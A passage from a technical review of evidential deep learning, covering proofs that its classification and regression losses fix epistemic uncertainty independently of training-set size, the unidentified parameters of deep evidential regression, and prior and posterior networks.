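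In the first experiment, the fact that the uncertainty score stayed constant matters more than its level. By default Shen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0001, which gives a target vacuity of 0.001 with ten classes. A user could easily mistake this low value for a sign that training had removed the model's ignorance, but the target would be just as low after a few hundred images. The experiment also addresses the objection that real networks never reach the optimum the theorem describes, because the networks' scores did not change with the amount of data, whatever point they reached.

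### An earlier argument and its errors

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman had raised the same complaint in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), which opened the theoretical study of these losses. They required the epistemic uncertainty of a learned second-order distribution to fall, on average, as the sample grows. They also required the distribution to shrink, with unlimited data, to a point mass, which puts all its probability on a single first-order distribution.

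They then considered the outer logarithmic loss with an entropy penalty weighted by $\lambda$. They argued that with $\lambda=0$, the best output is a point mass from the start, so there is no uncertainty to reduce. With $\lambda$ too large, the output never becomes a point mass, even in the limit of infinite data. With $\lambda$ positive but too small, they claimed, the first requirement fails again.

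Shen and colleagues found an error in the proofs of the second and third claims. Both proofs take the differential entropy of a point mass to be 0, when it is $-\infty$. Differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous quantities, can be negative. A uniform distribution over an interval of width $w$ has entropy $\log w$, which falls without limit as the interval narrows. With two classes, the flat belief has a differential entropy of 0, the highest possible value, so the error gives complete certainty the same penalty as complete ignorance.

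With the correct value, a point mass incurs an infinite penalty for any positive $\lambda$, so it cannot minimise the loss, and the third claim fails. The first claim stands, and it also follows from the formula for $Q^\star$, whose concentrations grow without limit as $\lambda$ tends to zero. The second holds more broadly, because the target keeps a fixed width for every positive $\lambda$, not only for large ones. The loss is therefore lowest at zero uncertainty without a penalty and at a fixed amount of uncertainty with one.

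### Comparison with retrained models

These results judge the network against a Bayesian who counts labels, and a critic could object that evidential methods were never meant to imitate one. Jürgens and colleagues use a standard that needs no prior. They imagine repeatedly drawing a fresh training set of size $N$ from the same source, training an ordinary first-order network on it, and recording its prediction for an input $x$. They call the resulting distribution of predictions the reference distribution $q_N(\theta\mid x)$. If the prediction barely changes between training sets, the data are enough to determine it, but if it changes a great deal, it depends on the particular sample and the network should report high epistemic uncertainty.

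For a fair coin, the ordinary learner predicts the observed frequency of heads. The reference distribution is the distribution of that prediction over repeated samples of $N$ tosses, and its standard deviation is $0.5/\sqrt N$. The evidential target at $\lambda=0.01$ is Beta(51, 51) for every $N$.

| Tosses $N$ | Standard deviation of the reference distribution | Standard deviation of the evidential target, $\lambda=0.01$ |
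|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.049 |

The two agree when $N$ is about $1/\lambda$. The network is overconfident when $N$ is smaller than this and underconfident when $N$ is larger.

Jürgens and colleagues prove two theorems about outer losses. The first concerns training without a penalty. If the first-order loss is convex and the network is flexible enough to output any distribution, then a solution that gives a point mass at every training input minimises the loss. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss of many candidate predictions is never lower than the loss of their average, so replacing $Q$ with a point mass at its average never increases the loss. A point mass cannot match the reference distribution, because any real training set is finite and retraining would give somewhat different predictions.

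The second theorem adds the penalty and also covers inner losses, but it shows only that, for any source of data, some $\lambda$ and some input exist for which the network's distribution differs from the reference. The proof rewrites the penalised problem as minimising the label loss under the constraint that the departure from the flat distribution, summed over all training inputs, stays below a limit determined by $\lambda$. Jürgens and colleagues call this limit an uncertainty budget. If $\lambda$ is small enough, the outputs can become sharper than the reference distribution.

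Setting $\lambda=1/N$ nearly reproduces the reference for the coin, but a classifier has no equivalent choice of $\lambda$. The number of relevant training examples differs from one input to the next, while a single $\lambda$ sets the same total concentration for all of them. Shen and colleagues argue that their formula implies a mismatch for any specific $\lambda$. The table supports this in the sense that a fixed $\lambda$ can fit at most one sample size.

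Checking agreement with the reference distribution is only possible in a simulation, because drawing fresh training sets requires access to the source of the data. Jürgens and colleagues built one with two classes and a single input feature $x$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5. The probability of the first class was $0.5+0.4\sin 2\pi x$, which runs from 0.5 to 0.9. The labels are so noisy that a learner needs many of them to estimate this curve accurately. The study used training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, and approximated the reference distribution by resampling the training set 100 times and training an ordinary network on each resampled set. The evidential networks had the same architecture plus a second output, which let them produce a Beta distribution.

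Without a penalty, the outer loss gave very narrow bands around the prediction, close to the point mass that the first theorem describes. An entropy penalty with $\lambda=0.01$ widened the bands, but they still differed substantially from the reference, most of all for inputs above 0.5, where there was no training data. This happened at all three sample sizes. The inner loss gave wider bands in the run that Jürgens and colleagues plot, but another run on the same data could look very different.

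To see whether a better $\lambda$ would help, they measured the Wasserstein-1 distance between each network's distribution and the reference at 100 points between 0 and 1, for six values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5. This distance is the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It stayed relatively high both where the networks had training data and where they had none, and changing $\lambda$ by orders of magnitude did not much alter the pattern.

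They also trained 40 networks from different starting weights on the same 1,000 examples, for up to 15,000 passes through the data. With the unpenalised outer loss, the average concentrations were still growing at the end, so the network's certainty depends on when training stops. The penalty greatly slowed this growth. With the unpenalised inner loss, the concentrations varied widely between runs, which is consistent with a loss that does not depend on the spread of $Q$. The penalty also reduced this variation.

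Jürgens and colleagues do not present the reference distribution as the true epistemic uncertainty, because it changes with the architecture, loss and optimiser of the first-order network. Its spread also measures only how much predictions vary between samples, so it misses errors that all the retrained networks share. It is still a reasonable minimum standard, since a network meant to represent its own uncertainty about a prediction should at least reflect how easily a different sample would have changed that prediction.

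### How far the results reach

The formula for $Q^\star$ describes the global minimum of the loss for an unrestricted network with unlimited data. Real training can stop far from that minimum, as it did for the CIFAR-100 images that Pandey and Yu found stuck with almost no evidence. The total concentration at the minimum is the same, $K+1/\lambda$, even with a single training example, provided that each image occurs once, with one label, and the network is flexible enough to fit every image separately. The loss is then lowest when the network adds $1/\lambda$ to the concentration of the labelled class. Unlimited data make the average prediction right but do not affect the vacuity.

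The theorem also does not cover inputs unlike the training data, because the loss is averaged only over the training distribution. The output for an unusual image depends on how the network extrapolates, and the loss does not encourage or discourage high vacuity there unless the designer adds unusual examples to the training set.

The formula belongs to outer logarithmic losses with a penalty on the whole of $Q$, and other losses have other targets:

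- **Squared error with the full penalty.** The target density is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert\theta-\eta\rVert^2/\lambda)$. This is a bell curve around $\eta$, cut off at the edges of the set of possible distributions, and the network approximates it with the closest Dirichlet. Its width depends on $\lambda$ and not on the sample.
- **Squared error with a penalty on misleading evidence only**, as Sensoy and colleagues designed it. When the label is certain, evidence for the correct class lowers the error and costs nothing. The loss therefore has no finite minimum, and vacuity heads to zero as training continues, even with few examples.
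- **The first prior networks**, which used the divergence in the opposite direction. They aim at a mixture of sharp Dirichlets, one for each class, weighted by $\eta$. For an ambiguous image a single Dirichlet has to spread itself across all of them, which Shen and colleagues offer as a reason for the poor accuracy of these networks.
- **Inner logarithmic loss with a very weak penalty.** The network prefers the widest Dirichlet whose average is $\eta$. If the concentrations cannot fall below 1, that is (7, 2, 1) for the blurred photographs. The vacuity of 0.3 is then just three times the probability of the rarest class.

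Shen and colleagues name one method that their proof does not cover, a variant of the squared-error loss that weights errors by the Fisher information of the Dirichlet, a measure of how sensitive the distribution is to its parameters. They expect it to fit some other arbitrary target, and a simple argument supports them. The expected loss on one kind of input depends on its label distribution and on the designer's settings, so if those settings stay fixed as the dataset grows, the output that minimises the expected loss cannot depend on the sample size. That output can change with the sample size only if the sample size enters the loss some other way, for instance through a weight that changes with the data or, as Shen and colleagues recommend, through a target built from many retrained models.

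### The Bayesian reformulations of 2026

Two papers from 2026 rebuild evidential learning on Bayesian foundations. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats the network's output as the result of a tempered Bayesian update, in which one label counts as $\tau$ labels. The target for an image with label $y$ is the prior Dirichlet with $\tau$ added to the concentration of class $y$, and the penalty weight is $\lambda=1/\tau$. This target is $Q^\star$ in different notation, so it still doesn't depend on the amount of training data.

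In the Bayesian derivation, evidence does not grow with the size of the dataset, because each photograph has its own unknown vector of probabilities and only one observed label. Evidence about a coin's bias accumulates over tosses because they all share that bias. If each toss came from a new coin, exact updating would add only one observation to the prior for each coin. The network behaves this way when $\tau=1$, and a larger $\tau$ only gives that one observation more weight.

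Liu and colleagues set $\tau$ to a constant divided by the running sum of the average total concentration $S$, and describe this as controlling the effective sample size. The sum grows during training, so $\tau$ falls and the penalty becomes stronger. The rule does not raise $\tau$ when the designer collects more labels, which it would have to do for the effective sample size to grow with the data.

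They show that for large $S$ the mutual information is approximately $(K-1)/2S$ nats and therefore proportional to vacuity, which they say agrees with the finding that evidential uncertainty does not reach zero even with unlimited data. They reserve "epistemic" for uncertainty about the network's weights, which evidential learning replaces with a single estimate, and instead call what vacuity measures "distributional uncertainty". The new name is more accurate, but by adopting it they concede that the method leaves out the uncertainty that more labels would remove, which is what matters to an agent deciding whether to ask.

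In their experiments on ordinary test images, vacuity, mutual information and the variance of the Dirichlet all changed together with $S$, as the formulas guarantee. The more informative test used images with increasing snow, brightness change, pixelation or noise. The three scores rose in similar ways, while the epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble followed a different trend. If the ensemble comes closer to measuring what retraining would change, this difference is further evidence that vacuity measures something else.

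*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* starts from the same model of one unknown probability vector per image and derives its loss from a lower bound on the likelihood of the label. This loss is the squared error plus a penalty on the whole distribution, with a weight $\beta$ that has the same role as $\lambda$. The weight was set by a search on validation data, to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for a set of blood-cell images. Extending the penalty to the correct class fixes one fault in the 2018 loss, since the evidence for a label that is certain no longer grows without limit. But the target is the bell curve described above, and its width depends on $\beta$.

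If the method caps the evidence for each of the $K$ classes at $E$, the total concentration cannot exceed $K(1+E)$, so vacuity cannot fall below $1/(1+E)$. The network learns the parameters that set the cap, so this lower bound can change during training, but the method does not set it according to the number of examples.

The sample size $n$ does appear in the paper's theory, in a bound on the gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data. The main term of that bound is proportional to

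$$\Big(\frac{1}{u_{\min}}-1\Big)\frac{1}{\sqrt n},$$

where $u_{\min}$ is the lowest vacuity that the network may output, which the proof assumes to be above zero. With $u_{\min}$ fixed, the bound tightens as $n$ grows. Suppose instead that vacuity shrank the way it does for someone counting labels, as $K/(K+n)$. The first factor would then be $n/K$, and the whole term would grow like $\sqrt n$. The guarantee improves with more data only if the network's vacuity does not fall as quickly as a label counter's would.

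## Deep evidential regression and its unidentified parameters

Evidential methods also exist for regression, where the target is a number, such as the distance to an object in a photograph. The usual classification losses push the amount of evidence towards a value the designer sets. In regression, the part of the loss that fits the data does not determine one kind of evidence, so a model can make the same prediction but divide its uncertainty between noise and ignorance in very different ways.

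### Four outputs and one likelihood

An ordinary probabilistic network for this task outputs the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of a Gaussian distribution, and the variance describes the noise. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, treat both as unknown and place a second-order distribution over them. They use the normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which does for a Gaussian what the Dirichlet does for classes:

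$$\sigma^2\sim\text{Inv-Gamma}(\alpha,\beta),\qquad \mu\mid\sigma^2\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\gamma,\frac{\sigma^2}{\nu}\right).$$

The network has four outputs for each input. The prediction is $\gamma$. The numbers $\nu$ and $\alpha$ act like counts of earlier observations, $\nu$ for the mean and $\alpha$ for the variance, and $\beta$ sets the scale of the noise. The two uncertainties follow in closed form:

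$$\underbrace{\mathbb E[\sigma^2]=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}}_{\text{aleatoric}}\qquad\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}[\mu]=\frac{\beta}{(\alpha-1)\,\nu}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by $\nu$, just as the variance of an average is the variance of one measurement divided by the number of measurements.

A training label gives one measured distance $y$, and no label gives $\mu$ or $\sigma^2$. Averaging the candidate Gaussians over the second-order distribution produces a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The loss is its negative logarithm plus a penalty:

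$$\mathcal L=-\log \mathrm{St}_{2\alpha}\!\big(y\mid\gamma,\,w^2\big)+\lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha),\qquad w^2=\frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha}.$$

Here $w$ is the width of the curve and $2\alpha$ is its degrees of freedom, with small values meaning heavy tails. The first term is an inner loss, and the second penalizes errors more when the evidence is large. Amini and colleagues could not reuse the classification penalty, because the divergence from a normal-inverse-gamma distribution with no evidence is undefined. When they allowed a tiny amount of evidence instead, the results were extremely sensitive to the amount chosen.

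"Deep Evidential Regression" compares the method with dropout and five-member ensembles on nine standard datasets. The method had the best likelihood scores, or tied for the best, and ran about three to four times as fast. It was also used to train a depth-estimation model on more than 27,000 pairs of indoor photographs and depth maps. That model's calibration error was 0.033, compared with 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout, and its uncertainty rose on outdoor driving scenes, which were not in its training data.

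### One prediction, many splits

Suppose the network predicts a distance of 5 metres with $\alpha=2$. If $\nu=1$ and $\beta=1$, then $w^2=1\cdot2/(1\cdot2)=1$. If $\nu=4$ and $\beta=1.6$, then $w^2=1.6\cdot5/(4\cdot2)=1$ again. The two outputs give the same Student-t curve, so no measured distance can distinguish them. But the first has a noise variance of 1 and an epistemic variance of 1, while the second has a noise variance of 1.6 and an epistemic variance of 0.4. An agent that asks its mentor when the epistemic variance exceeds 0.5 would ask in the first case and act alone in the second.

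These are two points on a continuous line. Any $\nu$ gives the same curve if $\beta=2\nu/(1+\nu)$:

| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Penalty for an error of 1 metre, $\lambda=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 2.00 |

The total variance is 2 in every row. The data determine only three numbers, $\gamma$, $\alpha$ and $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$, but the network outputs four. Meinert and Lavin (2021) pointed this out in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* and asked how the network could learn the fourth with the penalty switched off. The missing constraint also weakens the benchmark results, because the likelihood scores are the same for every split of the variance and so test only the total.

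The penalty distinguishes between the rows, but it always favours the smallest $\nu$. Real measurements contain noise, so the error $|y-\gamma|$ never stays at zero, and the loss keeps falling as $\nu$ approaches zero along the line. In that limit the aleatoric variance vanishes and the network counts all the noise as epistemic uncertainty, however much data it has. Meinert and Lavin add that this minimum is numerically unstable, so in practice training does not reach it.

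Even $\alpha$, which the likelihood does determine, is hard to learn because it controls the tails of the Student-t distribution, where few measurements fall. Meinert and Lavin generated data from known Student-t distributions, fitted the distribution 200 times at each sample size, and found that the estimates were biased when samples were small.

### What training does with the freedom

If the loss has no useful minimum, the good experimental results need another explanation. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, looked for one in the training process. They repeated a test from the original paper, in which a small network learns $y=x^3$ from 1,000 points with $x$ between −4 and 4 and noise with a constant standard deviation of 3. They trained 50 networks from different starting weights and, like Amini and colleagues, saw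 high epistemic uncertainty outside the interval.

Meinert and colleagues then followed the parameters during training. The penalty pushes $\nu$ down in proportion to the current error, so $\nu$ falls fastest where the network is still far from the curve. As the fit improves, the push weakens, so the errors in the first few passes through the data largely determine how small $\nu$ becomes. The final value reflects how quickly the network learned each part of the curve. They conclude that the epistemic score uses convergence speed as a proxy for ignorance, which they say "arguably stretches the canonical definition".

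Fitting the width of the Student-t curve keeps $\nu$ from collapsing to zero. While errors are large, a wider curve fits better, and lowering $\nu$ widens it. Later the curve is too wide and has to narrow, which works against any further fall in $\nu$. Once the width is right, about 3 in this test, training can move $\nu$ towards zero along the line of equivalent splits, but by then the errors are small and the movement is slow. When Meinert and colleagues attached the penalty to a likelihood that did not contain $\nu$, training soon drove $\nu$ to zero within machine precision.

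The network often learns inputs that are scarce in the training data slowly, so learning speed can work as a proxy for scarcity. It fails when scarce inputs are easy to learn or common ones are hard. An unusual object that resembles familiar ones may be easy to fit after a few examples and receive low epistemic uncertainty, whereas a common but complicated scene keeps a high score because the network took long to learn it. Amini and colleagues conceded to a reviewer that their method does not guarantee high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, and pointed to their experiments. Shen and colleagues, whose theorem does not cover this loss, cite the same analysis and call the method's empirical success a likely optimisation artifact.

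### Noise that looks like ignorance

On the cubic curve, the aleatoric formula gave a standard deviation that peaked at about 0.7, although the true value was 3 throughout. The width $w$ came close to 3. Meinert and colleagues therefore advise using $w$ to estimate the noise and $1/\sqrt\nu$ to measure epistemic uncertainty. In the example above, $w$ is 1 metre for both outputs, but $1/\sqrt\nu$ is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. So the data determine the new aleatoric score, but the new epistemic score still depends on the path of training. It is also a unitless ratio, so only comparisons between inputs are meaningful.

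Because the penalty scales with the error, noisy inputs push $\nu$ down as well. To show this, Meinert and colleagues built a dataset that is flat except for a narrow spike, with noise ten times larger to the right of the spike than to the left. The network could not fit the spike, so its epistemic uncertainty should have been high there and equal on both sides. Under the original penalty it was uneven, because the noise on the right affected it. An agent that relied on this score would tend to consult its mentor about noisy cases, a mistake that separating the two uncertainties should prevent.

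Dividing the error by $w$ reduces the leak, since a large error then counts for less where large errors are normal. Amini and colleagues had used a similar normalised error in the one experiment they offered as evidence that their method separates the two uncertainties. Meinert and colleagues went further and replaced the Student-t curve with a Gaussian of variance $\sigma^2=\beta/\nu$:

$$\mathcal L'=\log\sigma^2+(1+\lambda\nu)\,\frac{(y-\gamma)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

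This made the epistemic score symmetric around the spike, but the scores varied more from one training run to the next. Meinert and colleagues think the original loss is stable partly because it has more parameters to adjust.

They also reran the depth-estimation test with the original scripts, changing only how they computed the epistemic score. The original score was nearly equal to $w$, the quantity they associate with noise, and $1/\sqrt\nu$ was less helpful. The calibration test checks how often the true depth falls within the range that the score implies. A score for ignorance alone would give ranges that are too narrow wherever the depths are noisy, so good calibration also suggests that the score includes total uncertainty.

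To explain why a measure of noise could help detect unfamiliar scenes, Meinert and colleagues trained a Gaussian network with no evidential part. After 26,000 steps, its standard deviation was a well-calibrated estimate of noise. After 45,000 steps, it was less well calibrated but better at separating indoor scenes from the unfamiliar outdoor ones. They suggest that the standard deviation tends to be too large where the model is badly wrong, so it can indicate the model's ignorance if the true noise is small. This explanation is speculative because the dataset is complex.

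They call the method a heuristic that users should validate carefully, and say that they cannot repair the underlying fault. But if high uncertainty only leads the system to reject its own decision and fall back on human supervision, they argue, the exact value matters little, and a heuristic that needs no unusual training examples is still valuable. This defence holds when the method ranks inputs correctly by uncertainty. The leak from noise and the speed of learning both affect that ranking, so an agent's designer would have to check both on the kinds of input the agent will receive.

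### The same freedom under other losses

Jürgens and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond one paper. Their theorem concerns inner losses without a penalty. With these losses, different Dirichlet distributions can lead to the same prediction, as can different normal-inverse-gamma distributions, so many outputs minimise the loss equally well and cover a wide range of epistemic uncertainty.

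For counts, such as the number of calls in an hour, the parameters are identifiable. The standard model combines a Poisson distribution with a Gamma distribution over its rate, and each Gamma leads to a different prediction. Jürgens and colleagues still regard the epistemic score as arbitrary, because training only finds the Gamma whose prediction fits the counts best. If calls come in bursts for reasons the inputs don't capture, the best-fitting Gamma is wide, and it would stay wide even with unlimited data.

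Outer losses remove the ambiguity in $\nu$ but settle it without regard to the evidence. For the normal-inverse-gamma, the expected logarithmic loss is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}(y-\gamma)^2+\tfrac1\nu-\psi(\alpha)+\log\beta+\log 2\pi\Big].$$

In the unpenalised outer loss, $\nu$ appears only in a term proportional to $1/\nu$, so raising $\nu$ always lowers the loss, and the epistemic variance tends to zero. An entropy penalty of weight $\lambda$ adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\log\nu$, so the minimum is at $\nu=1/\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.01$, the epistemic variance at that minimum is 1% of the aleatoric variance at every training input, regardless of the number of training examples. This agrees with Shen and colleagues, who found that two outer-loss methods for regression have the same defect as the classification losses. On the same data, the original penalty pushes $\nu$ towards zero,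 while the unpenalised outer loss pushes it towards infinity.

Jürgens and colleagues also ran the cubic test with 100, 500 and 1,000 points. They again compared the evidential networks with a reference distribution, this time built from ordinary networks that each learned a mean and a standard deviation. The average predictions matched the reference closely, but the epistemic uncertainty did not. With the outer loss, the distribution of the mean narrowed towards a point, and the entropy penalty did not improve the match. In another test with 40 starting points, $\nu$ kept growing when there was no penalty, and the results for the inner loss varied greatly between runs. Because they used an entropy penalty with both losses, the simulation does not directly test the error-based penalty of Amini and colleagues.

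### Repairs

Several corrections improve the fit and leave the split as it was. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) identifies a region of high uncertainty in which gradients shrink to zero, much like the images without evidence in classification, and adds a term to restore learning. *ConfEviSurrogate* (2025), a method for approximating expensive simulations, adds a term of this general kind:

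$$(y-\gamma)^2\,\frac{\nu(\alpha-1)}{\beta(1+\nu)}.$$

This is the squared error divided by the total variance. It depends on $\nu$ and $\beta$ only through the combination that the likelihood determines, so it has the same value in every row of the table above.

To choose a row, the designer has to add an assumption or new information. Meinert and Lavin tie the two counts together with a constant $r$, so that $2\alpha=r\nu$. With $\alpha=2$, setting $r=1$ gives $\nu=4$ and the split of 1.6 and 0.4, while $r=4$ gives $\nu=1$ and equal parts. The designer's choice of $r$ therefore sets the scale of the split, as Meinert and Lavin acknowledge, and anyone who needs absolute values has to rescale them afterwards. Differences between inputs come from $\alpha$, so the epistemic share depends on how heavy the tails of the errors are, and occasional wild readings in the measurements would be mistaken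 for ignorance.

*PEEL* (2026) brings in new information, for computed tomography, which reconstructs images of the body from X-rays. Physicists can simulate the noise in a scan, so the method trains a separate output on simulated noise to predict the aleatoric variance $a$. The likelihood supplies $\alpha$ and $c=\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$, and algebra gives the rest:

$$\beta=a(\alpha-1),\qquad \nu=\frac{\beta}{c-\beta}.$$

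In the example $c$ is 2, so a simulated noise variance of 1.6 gives $\beta=1.6$ and $\nu=4$. The epistemic variance is then the part of the total variance that the simulated noise does not explain. This is meaningful if the simulation is accurate, although it can include model errors that more data would not remove. If the simulated noise exceeds the fitted total, $\nu$ is negative and the method has no valid answer. Few fields have a simulator good enough to supply $a$.

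### Use in the sciences

The method is widely used, and many users in 2025 and 2026 present the original formulas as truly separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) says that the four parameters define both uncertainties "in a rigorous way". *A Physics-Aware Variational Graph Autoencoder for Joint Modal Identification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which estimates how structures vibrate, describes an analytical decomposition into the two parts. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes the epistemic part as the uncertainty that shrinks with more relevant data, but the likelihood does not enforce this property.

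Other users take the warning into account. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), which predicts quantities for particle collisions, compares the usual penalty with the tied counts $2\alpha=\nu$. *Theoretical Study on the Evidential Learning-based Variational Autoencoder* (2026) notes that giving an output a probabilistic meaning does not make it identifiable from the loss. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, discuss evidential learning for completeness and use ensembles, Bayesian networks and other methods as examples in their review.

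*ELECTRIC* (2026), another tomography method, uses the epistemic variance to set how strongly a learned prior shapes the image, even though it cautions that the four outputs need not be an exact Bayesian posterior and that their usefulness has to be shown by tests. It also describes a version in which the network outputs an imaginary sample of size $n$ and the standard Bayesian update computes the four parameters. That update adds $n$ to both $\nu$ and $2\alpha$, so it ties the two counts much as Meinert and Lavin do.

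Many users calibrate the outputs after training. *EPIC* (2026), which predicts the forces between atoms, notes that the raw variances can be too large or too small and need calibration. *ConfEviSurrogate* uses conformal prediction, which adjusts prediction intervals on held-out data until they contain the true value as often as intended. Both methods compare predictions with observed values, so they can correct the total variance of 2 in the example. An agent's threshold on the epistemic part would still depend on which $\nu$ the training happened to reach.

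## Dependence on out-of-distribution training data and density models

The losses described so far do not determine what an evidential network outputs for an input unlike its training data. Prior networks and posterior networks are meant to address this. Prior networks also train on a supplied set of unusual inputs, and posterior networks estimate how densely the training data cover the region around each input. They fail for different reasons, because a prior network depends on which unusual inputs the designer supplied, while a posterior network depends on the features it extracts and on its density estimate.

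### Prior networks

*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) separates three sources of uncertainty. Data uncertainty is aleatoric, model uncertainty concerns the network's weights, and distributional uncertainty arises when an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. A prior network should express distributional uncertainty through the shape of its Dirichlet. A clear photograph of a cat should produce a sharp Dirichlet concentrated near certainty in one class, an ambiguous photograph should produce a sharp Dirichlet centred on an even split between classes, and an unfamiliar object should produce a flat one. Malinin and Gales left out model uncertainty, assuming that a single estimate of the weights is good enough given suitable regularisation and enough data.

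The prior-network loss given earlier has a sharp target for ordinary images, with evidence $c$ for the labelled class, and a flat target for the supplied unusual ones. Some inputs could come from either set. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of the two sets at an input $x$, and let $\gamma$ be the weight on the unusual set. Under the version of the loss in use since 2019, collecting the terms as before gives the best output:

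$$\alpha_k(x)=1+c\,w(x)\,\eta_k(x),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\gamma\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

With $\gamma=1$, $w$ is the probability that $x$ came from the training data rather than the unusual set, if both were equally likely sources. The total evidence is $c$ times this probability, so the epistemic score comes from a classifier that tells the two sets apart. With three classes and $c=100$, the vacuity is 0.03 for an image that only the training data could contain, 0.06 for an image equally common in both sets, and 1 for an image that only the unusual set could contain.

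When both densities are practically zero, the input adds nothing to the loss and $w$ is undefined. Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and foxes is trained with landscapes as the unusual set. The loss then pushes the network towards a flat output for landscapes but does not constrain its output for an X-ray. The network may still treat the X-ray as unusual, but only if what it learned from landscapes happens to generalize to X-rays.

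Malinin and Gales acknowledge that the true distribution of unusual inputs is unknown and that no samples from it are available. They suggest generating artificial points at the edge of the training data or using a different real dataset. Either way, the designer decides in advance what counts as unfamiliar, but an agent most needs a mentor in situations nobody foresaw. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) extends the method to numerical targets. It notes that the loss function and training data specify a prior network's second-order behaviour, and contrasts this with ensembles.

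In the 2018 experiments, the prior network detected unusual images well. Detection is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that an unusual input receives a higher uncertainty score than an ordinary one, so 50% is chance. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and photographs of house numbers as the unusual inputs, the AUROC was 98.5% for the prior network, 90.8% for a softmax network and 90.6% for dropout. On Tiny-ImageNet, whose photographs of objects are closer to CIFAR-10, it was 94.6% for the prior network, 88.7% for the softmax network and 89.2% for dropout.

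Malinin and Gales also made the task harder by adding strong noise to images of handwritten digits, in both training and testing, and asking the networks to detect characters from other alphabets. The AUROC for the entropy of the softmax network's prediction, which mixes both uncertainties, fell from 98.8% to 58.4%. For the prior network, the AUROC for the differential entropy of its Dirichlet stayed at 99.8%, but the AUROC for its mutual information fell to 22.3%, which means the familiar digits usually got the higher score. Differential entropy and mutual information are both standard epistemic scores for a Dirichlet, and an agent's behaviour would depend heavily on which one its designer picked.

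*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) introduced the reverse KL divergence used in the formula above and reported better detection on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It also extended adversarial training by teaching the network to classify adversarial images correctly while reporting higher uncertainty on them. An attacker then had to change the prediction while keeping the uncertainty low, which took more computation than attacking networks with standard adversarial training or dropout.

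### Posterior networks

*Posterior Network* (2020) removes the need for unusual examples. As Shen and colleagues explain, its starting point was that a network that outputs concentrations directly can give arbitrary values for inputs it has never seen. A posterior network instead converts the input $x$ into a short list of features $z$ and computes

$$\alpha_k(x)=1+N_k\,p(z\mid k),$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training examples of class $k$ and $p(z\mid k)$ is the estimated density of that class's features at $z$. A normalising flow supplies the density. This is a network that reshapes a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, through reversible steps, so that the density at any point can be computed exactly. If there are 5,000 cat photographs and the density of cat features at $z$ is 0.002, the cat class receives 10 units of evidence. A density must integrate to 1, so it has to fall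 towards zero far from the training features, and the output there approaches the flat Dirichlet.

*Natural Posterior Network* (2021) extends the idea to predicting real numbers and counts. Its model fits one density to all the training data to set the total evidence $n(x)$, and a separate output sets the proportions between classes. For 100 classes, it needs one flow instead of a posterior network's 100.

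Both networks use the outer logarithmic loss with an entropy penalty, so their target total is $K+1/\lambda$ whatever the sample size. The factor $N_k$ makes them resemble the label counter from the coin example, but that counter's uncertainty shrinks with more data. If the designer collects ten times as many cat photographs, $N_k$ rises tenfold, and the loss favours a density one tenth as high. Training can reach this density by spreading the features out, for example by stretching each of six features by a factor of about 1.47.

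Posterior networks also need features that separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Training a network to tell cats, dogs and foxes apart doesn't require it to keep information that distinguishes a fox from a red lorry. If the lorry's features land among those of the foxes, even a perfect density estimate will lead to a high evidence value for the lorry. A prior network trained with lorries among its out-of-distribution examples would probably avoid this mistake.

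### The energy-based reading

Shen and colleagues argue that evidential networks work in much the same way as energy-based detectors, which make no claim to measure epistemic uncertainty. An energy-based detector is an ordinary classifier with logits $o_k$ and a score called the energy, $E(x)=-\log\sum_k\exp(o_k)$. Its training loss is

$$-\log p(y\mid x)+\tau\Big[\max\big(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}}\big)^2+\mathbb{E}_{x'}\max\big(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x')\big)^2\Big].$$

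The first term trains the classifier. The others push the energy of ordinary inputs below $m_{\text{in}}$ and the energy of supplied unusual inputs $x'$ above $m_{\text{out}}$. The parts of an evidential network match these closely:

| Energy-based detector | Evidential network |
|---|---|
| Exponentiated logits $\exp(o_k)$ | Concentrations $\alpha_k$ |
| Softmax prediction | Average prediction $\alpha_k/S$ |
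| Energy $E(x)$ | $-\log S$ |
| Margin for ordinary inputs, $m_{\text{in}}$ | $-\log(1/\lambda)$ |
| Margin for unusual inputs, $m_{\text{out}}$ | $-\log K$ |
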